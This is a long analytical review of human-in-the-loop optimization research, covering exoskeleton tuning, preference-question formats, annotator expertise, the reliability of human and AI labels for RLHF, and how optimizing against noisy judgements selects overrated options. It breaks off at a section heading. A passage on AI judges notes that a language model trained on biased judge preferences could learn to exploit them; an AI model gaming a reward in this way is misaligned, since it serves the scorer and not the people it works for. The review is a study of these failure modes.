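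*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) presents SFIHILO, a method intended for devices such as exoskeletons. It learns how the control settings affect measured outcomes, and uses the wearer's comparisons to learn how much the wearer values those outcomes. New wearers gradually adapt their movements, so the same setting can have a different effect later. The method therefore also learns how fast to discount older data.

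SFIHILO first estimates how far this adaptation had progressed at question number c:

p(c) = 1 − exp(−c / T)

A measurement from question c then receives the following weight at the current question t, before rescaling:

w = exp(−(p(c) − p(t))² / 2h²)

A larger T means the wearer adapts more slowly, and a larger h means the program discounts old measurements less. With T = 67 and h = 0.2, a measurement from question 10 has a weight of less than 1% at question 100, while one from question 50 has a weight of 46%. At question 300, a measurement from question 200 still has a weight of 98%, because the wearer has almost finished adapting. The weight therefore depends on how much the wearer has changed since the measurement, not just on its age.

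The program chooses the values of T and h that best predict measurements it has set aside. In tests with 30 simulated users, this worked almost as well as knowing the true rate of adaptation and predicted late outcomes better than a model without discounting. The gain was modest, partly because the simulated measurements were noisy.

The simulated wearers' preferences stayed the same throughout, so the simulations have not yet tested changing tastes. SFIHILO discounts old measurements of the body's response, but it gives old and new comparisons equal weight. Learning the right discount for comparisons would probably be harder, because a comparison only shows which of two options the person chose, whereas each trial in the standard simulation measured eight outcomes. The simulations also ran for up to 1,000 questions, which would take a real wearer about 33 hours at two minutes each.

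Other recent methods deal with changing goals, but their tests use artificial changes. *Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) smoothly varies the importance of several properties of molecules. *PEARL* (2026) gradually reverses the preferences of 75% of its simulated users over three training periods and then holds them fixed, on the grounds that real preferences settle after a transition. By the tenth period, its method was 3.6 points ahead of a simple greedy one. An artist who changes the objective between two rounds gives the program much less time to adapt.

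In that situation it may be better to ask users to report when their goal changes. The artist who changed his objective knew he had done so, and could have told the program if it had a button for announcing a new goal. The program could then have discounted his old answers at once, without having to infer the change from a few contradictory ratings. A button would not help with changes that people don't notice, such as a gradual rise in their standards.

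## How question format and expertise affect the feedback

An optimizer can only learn what people can express through its interface, and what they express may also depend on how much they know about the task. One online experiment compared question formats, and another compared users with different levels of experience.

### Six ways to ask

Ou and colleagues wrote up the first experiment in 2022 and posted it in October 2026. It had 360 participants. Half of them worked on summaries of three news articles, which a program generated with four adjustable parameters. The other half worked on the colours of three photographs, with five parameters. Each person used one of six interfaces:

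- Single rating: one option with a slider.
- Pair: two options, of which the person picks the better one or declares them equal.
- Several ratings: four options, each with its own slider.
- Forced ranking: four options in a strict order.
- Ranking with ties: the same, but options can share a rank.
- Ranking with distance: the person drags four options into boxes labelled "Excellent", "Good", "Fair", "Poor" and "Terrible". Options can share a box, and boxes can stay empty.

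All six also let people answer "I don't know".

A rating shows how good a person thinks an option is, but people use rating scales unevenly. *Resorting Media Ratings*, which describes a program that re-sorts items such as films by having the user compare them in pairs, notes that ratings tend to clump at the extremes. Someone who has given most films five stars can't use the scale to show which one is best. A comparison avoids this problem but doesn't show whether the person likes either option.

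Ranking with distance is meant to capture both kinds of information. Its labels also let the program compare summaries that never appeared together, such as one rated "Good" in round three and another rated "Poor" in round six. This only works if the labels keep the same meaning across rounds, so they are misleading when people become stricter during a session.

### What an answer costs

Converted to seconds, the statistical models in the paper give these approximate times:

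| | Pair | Ranking with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, per round | 40 s | 67 s |
| Summaries, per option | 19 s | 18 s |
| Photographs, per round | 7 s | 22 s |
| Photographs, per option | 3.4 s | 5.5 s |

Ou and colleagues conclude that pairs are not significantly faster per option. Their results support this for summaries, but the difference is significant for photographs.

Ranking four options also gives more information than choosing between two. Four options have 24 possible strict orders, so one ranking gives up to log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, while a choice between two gives at most one. For summaries, that makes up to about 4.1 bits a minute for rankings and 1.5 for pairs, compared with 12.7 and 8.5 for photographs. These limits ignore ties and mistakes, but rankings seem to help most when each option takes a long time to read. The advantage is smaller for photographs, which people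 can judge at a glance, and a few more mistakes in the rankings could cancel it.

People needed about seven rounds per summary with all the interfaces except the single rating, and roughly eight to ten per photograph. They needed significantly more rounds with single ratings than with pairs, as expected when each round shows only one option. The optimizer began choosing the options in the fifth round, so it controlled only about three rounds in a typical summary session. It therefore had little chance to learn more from one format than from another.

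These times and rounds come from fairly careful participants, because Ou and colleagues kept 360 of the 635 people they collected data from. They excluded, among others, people who answered implausibly fast, and a public website would get answers from such people too.

### Ties and "I don't know"

When judging summaries, people declared a tie for about 17% of pairs in ranking with distance and about 25% when they saw only two options. Ranking with distance still produced more ties per task, about seven compared with fewer than two, because each screen of four options contains six pairs. Ou and colleagues take the higher count as a sign that ranking with distance helps people express indifference, but the rates per pair don't support that.

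Ranking with ties is a fairer comparison because it also showed four options, and its rate was only about 7%. The boxes may explain the difference. Two summaries can both be "Good" even if one is slightly better, so someone who puts both in the same box may still prefer one.

The number of "I don't know" answers also depended on the format. In forced ranking of summaries, people gave about 1.1 such answers per task, roughly seven times as many as in ranking with distance. This is most likely because forced ranking had no way to declare a tie, so people used "I don't know" instead. If a designer counts these answers to measure how often people lack a preference, the count will partly reflect the missing tie option.

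As described, the optimizer learned only from the order of the options, so the distances people gave in ranking with distance did not directly affect the search. If this format helped the optimizer learn better than ranking with ties did, it could only be because people ordered the options differently.

### Checking the recommendation

Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with distance, mainly because they report that it led to higher learned utility than pairs and the other rankings in both tasks. Their results for summaries do not support this. In the table below, the gaps come from the paper, and the start and end values come from lines that Ou fitted to the same data in the thesis. A positive gap means that the format scored higher than ranking with distance.

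| Format | Summaries: average gap | Summaries: start to end | Photographs: average gap | Photographs: start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | +0.229 | 0.58 to 0.39 | −0.170 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Forced ranking | −0.007 | 0.28 to 0.67 | −0.061 | 0.31 to 0.67 |
| Ranking with ties | −0.024 | 0.25 to 0.74 | −0.062 | 0.30 to 0.66 |
| Ranking with distance | 0 | 0.27 to 0.70 | 0 | 0.37 to 0.59 |

For summaries, pairs scored significantly higher than ranking with distance, which did not differ significantly from the other two rankings. For photographs, ranking with distance scored highest, though its lead over the other rankings was small.

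The fitted lines complicate both results. With pairs, the learned utility of summaries started high and fell, so its average over the session equals that of ranking with distance. This does not match a gap of 0.229. With photographs, ranking with distance started highest and ended lowest, which matters because someone who wants one good photograph cares more about the end of the session than about the average.

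Even a consistent set of numbers would be hard to interpret, because latent utility has no natural zero. Adding 0.2 to the utility of every option doesn't change any predicted choice. The level of utility depends on the model's prior and on how the researchers scaled the results, so a higher level with one question format doesn't show that people using that format got better options.

The formats also used different optimizers. Both slider formats used ordinary Bayesian optimization, pairs used EUBO, and the three rankings used an extended version of EUBO. To check that the optimizers performed equally well, Ou and colleagues tested them on four artificial functions. They report that all of them beat random search, but this doesn't show that they performed equally well. Only the three rankings allow formats to be compared with the same optimizer.

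Ranking with distance has no clear advantage in the measured quality of the summaries either. Ou and colleagues report that it did better than pairs and forced ranking on length, but according to the signs in their table, its summaries were about 0.9 words longer, which is worse because the task was to shorten the text. On ROUGE-1, one measure of how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, several ratings scored 0.009 higher than ranking with distance, again the opposite of what the text reports. Both differences are too small to matter much in practice.

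The summaries became slightly shorter over the rounds, but none of the four measures of shared words changed significantly. Ou and colleagues count an optimization as successful if at least one measure improves consistently. With five independent measures and no real improvement, at least one would show a significant trend by chance about 23% of the time. The colour measures are even less informative, because a brighter or warmer photograph is not necessarily better.

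### Were people happier with lists?

After each task, participants answered four questions about their satisfaction on scales from 0 to 100. The statistical models give these averages:

| Format | Summaries | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | 69 | 58 |
| Ranking with distance | 65 | 60 |
| Ranking with ties | 59 | 64 |
| Forced ranking | 58 | 62 |
| Several ratings | 56 | 61 |

Ou and colleagues write that people were significantly more satisfied with lists than with pairs. For summaries, they report in the text an average of 73.67 for ranking with ties and 63.75 for pairs, but their models and reported test show pairs about ten points ahead. For photographs, ranking with ties was about six points ahead of pairs. Ranking with distance did not differ significantly from pairs in either task.

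The one clear advantage of ranking with distance was that people working on photographs felt they had given clearer feedback with it than with pairs, by 83 points to 69. There was no such difference for summaries.

The experiment therefore gives no strong reason to prefer ranking with distance to pairs in general. It would be reasonable to use pairs for options that people can judge at a glance and lists for options that take long to read. The argument for the labelled boxes is stronger, because they help determine when to stop. Picking A over B doesn't show whether A is good enough to keep. Four options in "Excellent" suggest that the search can end, and four in "Terrible" suggest that it should move somewhere else. Ranking with ties would record both cases as the same four-way tie.

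### Experienced users were less satisfied

Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023), in *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, asked whether people who know more about a task benefit more from human-in-the-loop optimization. Sixty participants gave feedback using ranking with distance, with twenty each working on summaries, photographs and simplified 3D models. The researchers expected experienced users to get better results and be more satisfied.

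They measured expertise by self-assessment, length of work experience and how recent that experience was. For summaries, the self-assessment was about English proficiency. Then they divided the participants in each task into novice, intermediate and experienced groups of six or seven.

The study's most solid result is that satisfaction differed significantly between the groups (p = .001) and was lower among experienced users. Expertise accounted for about 23% of the variation, a large effect, and the test correctly treated each person as one case.

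Part of the effect may come from the questionnaire. One of the four satisfaction questions was whether participants could do better alone than the AI. A skilled photo editor may truthfully answer yes even when the loop has produced a nice picture, which presumably lowers the satisfaction score. An analysis without this question would show how much of the effect remains.

Ou and colleagues also conclude that experienced users went through more rounds, but the difference was significant only for photographs (p = .008), not for summaries (p = .953) or 3D models (p = .751). The photograph result is weaker than it looks because the test must have counted each person's three photographs as separate cases. Its test statistic is 99, which is higher than a comparison of seven novices with six experienced users could produce.

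### Did novices reach expert quality?

Most of the 15 quality measures did not differ significantly between novices and experienced users. Ou and colleagues conclude that the loop can help novices perform at an expert level.

However, the study had hardly any experts. Nobody in the photograph or 3D model tasks called themselves an expert, and only one person in each called themselves "experienced". In the 3D task, nobody had a full year of work experience, and sixteen of the twenty participants rated their own skill as "none" or "novice", so at least three of the seven people in the experienced group must have given themselves one of those ratings. The professional artists in the earlier field study would be a better test.

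The groups were also too small to show that experienced users and novices did not differ. With seven people in one group and six in the other, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.7 standard deviations, which is very large. For the length of summaries, the confidence interval for the difference between the groups ran from −2.5 to 2.1 words, in texts of about 53 words, so the two groups were probably close. For the brightness of photographs, the interval ran from −10 to 12, while the novices' average change was close to zero, so the groups could have differed considerably.

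Ou and colleagues report that only one measure favours experienced users, who kept the surface of the 3D models closer to the original. However, the measure is a distance from the original, and the reported effect of +0.003 means a greater distance. Unless the sign is a misprint, the novices did slightly better on this measure.

This result doesn't support a strong conclusion in either direction. The p-value of .046 relies on 1,192 degrees of freedom from only 20 people. That many degrees of freedom is consistent with 20 data points per session, but people stopped after different numbers of rounds, so the analysis seems to have stretched all sessions to the same length. Basing the degrees of freedom on the number of people would raise the p-value to about .06. If 15 independent measures had no real differences, at least one would still reach p < .05 more than half the time.

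The study also can't show whether experienced users gave more reliable feedback. Ou and colleagues infer that they did because these users' learned utility was 0.03 higher, but higher utility doesn't indicate more consistent feedback. Measuring consistency would have required asking some questions twice.

### Good enough or the best

Ou and colleagues use two ideas from psychology, satisficing and maximizing, to explain why experienced users were less satisfied. Satisficing, which Herbert Simon described in the 1950s, means searching until something is good enough and then stopping. Maximizing means continuing to look for the best option. On this reading, novices satisfice and experienced users maximize.

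Maximizers could end up less satisfied without getting worse results. Suppose the quality of each new option is a random number between 0 and 1. Someone who accepts anything above 0.8 sees five options on average and gets one with a quality of about 0.9. Someone who only accepts options above 0.99 would need to see 100 on average, but twenty rounds of four options contain only 80. This person finds nothing acceptable about 45% of the time, even though the best of 80 options has an average quality of 0.988.

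The maximizer in this example gets a better result, as the job seekers did in "Doing better but feeling worse", a 2006 study by Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Barry Schwartz. The experienced users in the loop, however, felt worse without measurably doing better. Ou and colleagues did not measure whether participants tended to satisfice or maximize, so the explanation remains a guess. They also found no difference in the number of rounds in two of the three tasks, which counts somewhat against the explanation because maximizers should search longer.

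### The Pareto front

Ou and colleagues also use the idea of a Pareto front to explain the equal quality. When quality has several aspects, a result is Pareto optimal if no aspect can be improved without making another worse, and the front is the set of all such results. For example, suppose a program can produce a 40-word summary with six of an article's ten main facts and a 60-word summary with eight. Neither is better overall, because the first is shorter and the second includes more facts. A 60-word summary with five facts is worse than both, so it is not on the front.

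The program's parameters determine where this front lies, and feedback cannot move a result beyond it. Ou and colleagues argue that experienced users keep exploring after the machine has reached its front because they judge by more criteria than the machine can satisfy. If they are right, experienced users are dissatisfied because of the program's limits, and novices are content because they don't notice those limits.

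This is plausible, but the study did not locate the front. Ou and colleagues instead argue that the final results beat the initial ones. That would require at least one aspect to improve and none to get worse, but none of the five measures for summaries changed significantly over the rounds. For photographs, only contrast and colour temperature changed, and neither has a direction that is always better. Participants' own ratings did show a small improvement, rising by about four points out of 100 over a whole session.

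The front for summaries would be fairly easy to locate because the program has only four parameters. Researchers could generate thousands of summaries automatically, measure their length and how much of the article they preserve, and check where the participants' final choices lie. If both groups' choices were on the front, that would strongly support the explanation. If they were well below it, the loop would have stopped too early for everyone.

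### The missing random user

The equal quality has at least three possible explanations. Novices may judge as well as experienced users, the optimizer may compensate for their mistakes, or the answers may hardly affect the measured quality. The third explanation would fit the lack of improvement over the rounds. Simulating a user who ranks the options at random could help distinguish them. If random answers led to equally good summaries after the same number of rounds, reaching that quality would not require anyone's judgement.

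Ou and colleagues discuss such a random user but did not test one. They point out that, by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, even random choices will eventually produce a good result if they continue forever. In their conference talk slides, they sketched how quality might depend on expertise and put a question mark over the random user. In the thesis, Ou asks, as a thought experiment, which preference a machine would align to if someone deliberately answered at random.

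The outcome of a twenty-round session depends on how common good settings are, and the lemma is of little use in predicting it. Suppose one random setting in 50 satisfies the user. With four random options per round, the chance that at least one satisfying option has appeared is 43% after seven rounds and 80% after twenty. If only one setting in 1,000 is good enough, the chance after twenty rounds is 8%. When one in 50 is good enough, a person could steer the search at random and still often do well, as long as they recognize a good result and stop.

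Steering the search and deciding when to stop are therefore separate skills, and the random user would replace only the steering. For summaries, running this random-user baseline would take almost no extra work, because the researchers already had the optimizer and automatic measures. For photographs, they could show each participant the final picture from their own session next to one from a session with random answers, without revealing which is which. If participants did not prefer their own pictures, their answers had not helped the search.

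### When to stop

Because people could not stop before the fifth round, someone who liked a summary on the first screen still had to judge several more screens, at about a minute each. This wastes considerable time for people who are happy with "good enough". In a real application, the "I'm satisfied" button should work from the first round.

The user's satisfaction is a good reason to stop when the task is purely personal, but a weaker one when the task is to summarize an article. In the interface study, users who compared pairs were about ten points more satisfied than users who ranked with ties allowed, but their summaries shared slightly fewer words with the human-written ones. Shared words are a crude measure of quality, but a person who has not read the article carefully cannot tell whether the summary leaves out an important fact. For such tasks, the loop could check the facts separately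 before it accepts the user's click.

If an experienced user remains dissatisfied, more rounds may not help. Ou and colleagues suggest that designers treat this dissatisfaction as a sign that the underlying program needs improvement. For example, a photographer may want to brighten a face in shadow, but the study's five parameters apply to the whole picture, so no combination brightens only the face. After several rounds of "Poor" ratings, the program could offer a tool for editing parts of the picture instead of another four variants.

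## How reliable the human judgements behind language models are

A photo program learns from the one person it serves, but in RLHF a single reward model learns from many people's judgements of pairs of replies, often with only one judgement per pair. Disagreement between people then looks the same as inconsistency within one person. Suppose 70% of the judgements favour reply A over reply B. Everyone may prefer A and err 30% of the time, or 70% of the people may firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B. The logistic model gives A a lead of 0.85 in both cases. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two, because they would repeat their first answer 58% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

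Widely used RLHF datasets rarely contain repeated questions, so researchers have mostly had to measure consistency in less direct ways.

### Similar prompts, different scores

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotations do not reflect genuine preferences. The researchers searched two datasets for cases where one person had scored two similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One dataset, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot replies in their own conversations. The other, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains 100 people's ratings of the harmfulness of 150 prompts.

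Ghafouri and colleagues count 136 inconsistent pairs of scores out of 683 (20%) in the PRISM dataset, but an appendix puts the rate at about 55%. The 20% is a poor measure of inconsistency because they matched scores by prompt rather than by answer. Only 65 of the 136 pairs concern the same answer, and a person can consistently give a good answer 80 points and a bad one 40. The 55% probably has the same problem, since PRISM participants began each conversation by scoring up to four models' replies to the same message.

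In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 cases (36%) count as "inconsistent", but this count comes from only seven pairs of prompts. For four of these pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected different scores, for example because one prompt asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. They classify 106 of the 240 cases (about 44%) as ones in which the scores differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction. In those cases, people had noticed a real difference between the prompts.

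The other three pairs are better evidence, because the two prompts in each make nearly the same request in different words. In these pairs, 29% of the scores were more than 15 points apart, and 17% were more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

These three pairs also allow a small test of the objection that such errors cancel out when many people answer:

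| Subject of the two prompts | People more than 30 points apart | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

More than a fifth of the people contradicted themselves badly about the app, yet the averages are almost equal. For the reactor, a 15-point gap remains after averaging over 91 people. The wording may have swayed them, or they may have thought that a plan to "maximize reactor power output" really was less dangerous. Three pairs are too few to tell whether averaging typically removes nearly all of the inconsistency, as it did for the app, or leaves a good deal of it, as it did for the reactor.

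Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given different scores to the same reply from the same model. One annotator gave a chatbot's answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference. That label seems right for a reply to a greeting. But they selected these cases because the scores differed, so they do not show how often people contradict themselves.

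### Does inconsistency change the verdicts?

The paper claims that removing the less consistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It measures consistency by dividing how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, by how much they vary across random sets of prompts. This does not test whether people give the same prompt the same score twice. A theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, so someone who carefully distinguishes them can seem less consistent than someone who gives them all 100. This may be why the "consistent" annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average.

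The headline figure is also doubtful. The appendix reports that verdicts reversed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The headline figure may be the sum of the two, which is 28, or 18.7%. Each simulated verdict also came from only five annotators, and the dataset deliberately includes prompts on which people disagree, so many verdicts would be close votes that a different sample of five could easily reverse.

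### Ten people, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, includes a real retest. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own chat history, one written with access to their stored memories and one without. They could rate one answer much better, slightly better, or about the same as the other. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

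They favoured the same answer in 51 of the 75 pairs (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. This fits the idea that people err more on close pairs, but with so few comparisons, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six.

By the formula for repeated questions, 68% agreement implies an error rate of 0.2. That is probably too high, because a second answer of "about the same" counted as disagreement. In the full dataset, 18% of the judgements were ties. If ties were equally common in the retest, people who stated a preference both times made the same choice about 83% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 0.09. Learning could still work at either rate. But these people were judging answers to their own questions, and annotators who judge strangers' conversations may be less consistent.

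The study's reward model predicted strong preferences correctly 72.8% of the time, which the paper describes as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. A model could exceed the retest rate, however, because errors in either of a person's two answers lower that rate.

### Swapped choices

Other experiments test whether people notice when someone swaps their choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed at once in 13% of these trials, and in at most 26% by any measure. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap "choice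 blindness".

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with chatbot replies. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs. Four times per person, Wu labelled the rejected reply as that person's choice on the next page and asked them to justify it. People objected in only 18 of the 200 cases, or 9%. In 42 cases their explanation fitted the swapped reply, and in 69 it fitted the one they had really chosen. The other 71 explanations were too vague to match to either.

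Wu treats this as evidence that the preferences behind RLHF are unstable. But the swap came after the choice, so the label was already on record, and ordinary annotation platforms do not swap anything. The 69 explanations that fitted the original choice also suggest people often still knew what they had liked about it.

People who don't object to a swap may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tracked the pupils of people who were choosing between photographs. Participants' pupils widened after swaps even when they raised no objection, and they often failed to report swaps they had noticed. Wu replies that unreported detection makes no difference to a system that collects only labels, but it does matter to the question here, which is whether the person had a preference.

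Noticing a swap would not be strong evidence that the original choice was reliable, because someone who clicked at random could still remember which reply they clicked. Choice blindness therefore gives little information about how many labels are wrong, and a larger retest would be much more useful.

### How many wrong labels a reward model can take

The share of wrong labels in real datasets is uncertain. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) reports that it may exceed 20%. In HH-RLHF, a large public dataset from Anthropic, researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of pairs, from which Wu infers that 10 to 15% of the labels are wrong. If the researchers and annotators used the same standard and made errors independently at the same rate, that level of agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%. Differences in taste could explain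 some of the disagreement.

Wu then added errors to HH-RLHF by randomly reversing up to half of its 160,800 training labels, and trained two small reward models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The average amount by which a model scored the preferred reply above the other fell by half when 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Reported accuracy changed little, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

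Wu regards the halved lead as hidden damage, but most of it follows from the arithmetic. If a share s of the labels is reversed at random, a reply that used to win with probability P now wins with probability

s + (1 − 2s)P

With s = 0.25, a lead of 1 on the logistic scale shrinks to 0.47, but the better reply is still ahead. A model that learns the smaller lead has correctly learned that the labels are less reliable. The shrinkage matters if something else depends on the size of the lead, but not if the model only has to rank replies.

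Stable accuracy can hide changes in individual verdicts, though. With 10% of the labels reversed, the model changed its verdict on about 11% of the test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, roughly 6% of the verdicts must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Many of these changes were probably on close pairs, where the original verdict was already nearly a guess. The test labels also contain errors, so they can't reliably identify which verdicts improved.

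Errors on close pairs changed the most verdicts. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on which the model's lead was smallest, 40% of its verdicts changed, compared with 23% when he reversed the 30% with the largest lead. Like the robot experiments with the same design, this test exaggerates the danger, because Wu reversed every selected label.

Tests with random labels also show a gradual decline in accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on the original labels reached 84% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a model scores the better of two replies higher. It reached 80% when a quarter of the training labels were random, 76% when half were, and 53% when all were. Random labels are right about half the time, so roughly a quarter of the labels were wrong when the model reached 76%. In *PaTaRM* (2025), a standard reward model fell to chance when half the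 labels were reversed, as any model trained on those labels would.

More data can make up for much of this noise, although Aouad and colleagues predict in theory that noisy labels require more comparisons before the reward grows as it does with clean ones. So if errors are random, a large dataset with a quarter of its labels wrong can still produce a fairly good reward model. But some errors, such as those on the reactor prompts, are not random.

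### Are AI judges more consistent?

Developers increasingly replace annotators with language models. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. Its rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias.

How consistently an AI judge repeats its verdicts depends on its settings. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, and several repeated their verdicts almost perfectly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where the temperature was 1, a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time, and different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. The paper compares the 86% with human figures of 81% and 66%, but those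 measure agreement between different people, so it is fairer to compare them with the 76%. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time on one benchmark.

Norman and colleagues also found that a consistent judge can be badly biased. Qwen 3 8B had a retest reliability above 0.95 but favoured one position on the screen in 69% of its verdicts. Showing every pair in both orders can largely correct this bias. Not all AI judges have it, as Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no position bias.

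Other biases are harder to correct. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users preferred the answer that drew on their personal memories in 45% of the clear cases, while GPT-5.2 preferred it in 67% and a specialized reward model in 81%. Repeating the models' judgements would have produced the same bias, and a language model trained on them could learn to exploit it.

Using several AI judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly the errors of different judges correlate. From the average correlation ρ between n judges, they calculate the number of independent judges that would give equally precise evidence:

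n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main panel had ten judges, made by prompting five small open-weight models in two ways each. Their errors correlated at ρ = 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, averaging 92% on RewardBench, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was 93% accurate, compared with the 98% expected from three independent judges of the same accuracy.

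Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark, because good judges will all be marked wrong on a pair with the wrong label. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently misjudges another 4% of the pairs. Measured accuracy would then be about 92% and the correlation between judges' errors about 0.46, even though the judges share no bias. Hossain and colleagues checked that wrong labels hardly affect the correlation, but the check they report is on the small models, which make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels make little difference. The high correlation between the strongest judges is therefore weaker evidence of a common bias than it seems.

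On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the same three model judges matched the labels only 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote did slightly worse, at 68%. Labelling errors could explain this only if they were very common. It seems more likely that the models share a standard that differs from the annotators', though this doesn't show whose standard is better.

How well AI judges match people also depends on how well people match each other, so a model's agreement with people is a poor measure of its quality when those people hardly agree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In the seven studies with the more reliable human labels, people agreed with each other at 0.61, and all but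 the oldest model agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the figures were 0.28 for people and 0.29 to 0.44 for the models.

Developers still find AI judges attractive because they cost less. If each person errs 20% of the time, a majority vote of five independent people is right about 94% of the time and costs at least five dollars per pair. The three strong models came close to that accuracy on RewardBench for a few cents at most. But adding people keeps making the human majority more accurate, while adding similar models to a panel soon stops helping.

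A developer can also combine human and AI labels. *RLTHF* (2025) started from labels by GPT-4o and had people label only a selected 6 to 7% of the pairs. Models trained on the result won more comparisons than models trained entirely on human labels. With GPT-4o's labels alone, the win rate was 6.5 points below that of human labels for dialogue but only one point below for summaries. Part of the combined method's advantage came from cleaning the data before training, so the result does not show that the AI labels were better than the human ones.

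## When optimization selects for human mistakes

Developers use a reward model to find the replies it scores highest, much as the photo program looks for the copy that a person will judge best. This kind of search favours overrated options as well as good ones, and the longer it runs, the more overrated the option it picks is likely to be.

### The best-judged of 100 options

Suppose each option has a true value V, meaning how well it really serves the person, and the person judges it to be worth

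J = V + E

where E is the error. V and E are jointly normal across the options, and both average zero. If the person judges 100 options and keeps the one with the highest J, that judgement is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. An option judged at j has an expected true value of j · Cov(V, J) / Var(J), so the expected true value of the winner is

2.5 · Cov(V, J) / sd(J)

Here sd(J) is the standard deviation of the judgements. The covariance Cov(V, J) is positive if better options tend to get higher judgements.

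If the true values have a standard deviation of 1, someone who judges perfectly gets an option worth 2.5. If the person makes errors that are independent of the true values and have the same spread, the covariance between the judgements and the true values is 1 and the standard deviation of the judgements is √2, so the winner is worth only 1.8. The person thinks it is worth 3.5, about twice its true value. With errors three times as large, the winner is worth 0.8.

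| Options judged | Worth of winner, no errors | Worth of winner, errors as large as value spread | Overstatement | Worth of winner, errors three times as large | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 11.0 |

Judging more options increases the overstatement, but the winner still gets better. The improvement may not be worth the effort, since judging 10,000 options instead of 100 improves the winner by only 0.4 with the larger errors.

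Judging the winner again removes the overstatement if the errors are random, but not if they are systematic. With random errors, a person who judged the winner at 3.5 would, on average, judge it at 1.8 the next day. This drop could easily be mistaken for a stricter standard, so some apparent drift may just reflect a first rating that was too high.

An option picked at random is worth 0 on average, so in this model selection does harm only if Cov(V, J) is negative. That covariance equals Var(V) + Cov(V, E), so people have to overrate bad options by enough to outweigh the real differences between options. This is impossible if the errors are no more spread out than the true values. If the errors are twice as spread out, it happens when the correlation between error and value is below −0.5. At a correlation of −0.75, searching more options makes the result worse. The highest-rated option is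 worth −0.5 on average out of 10, −0.9 out of 100, and −1.1 out of 1,000. People who systematically favour what is bad for them would therefore do better to choose at random.

### When a few errors are enormous

Suppose the chance of an error greater than x falls only as 1/x², a heavy tail that makes very large errors much more common than in a normal distribution. The largest of 100 errors is then typically around 10, and the largest of 10,000 around 100, while the best true value rises only from 2.5 to 3.9. Among 10,000 options, the winner is nearly always the one with the largest error. Because these errors are unrelated to true value, the winner's expected true value falls back towards that of a random pick, and a long search loses most of what a short one would have gained. The long search still does no worse than a random pick on average, because a higher true value can only improve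 an option's chance of winning.

People's answers can't contain errors this large, because a rating from one to five stars can't be wrong by more than four stars. But a program that learns a utility function from such ratings can assign extreme values to options unlike any that people have judged.

### Reward models past their peak

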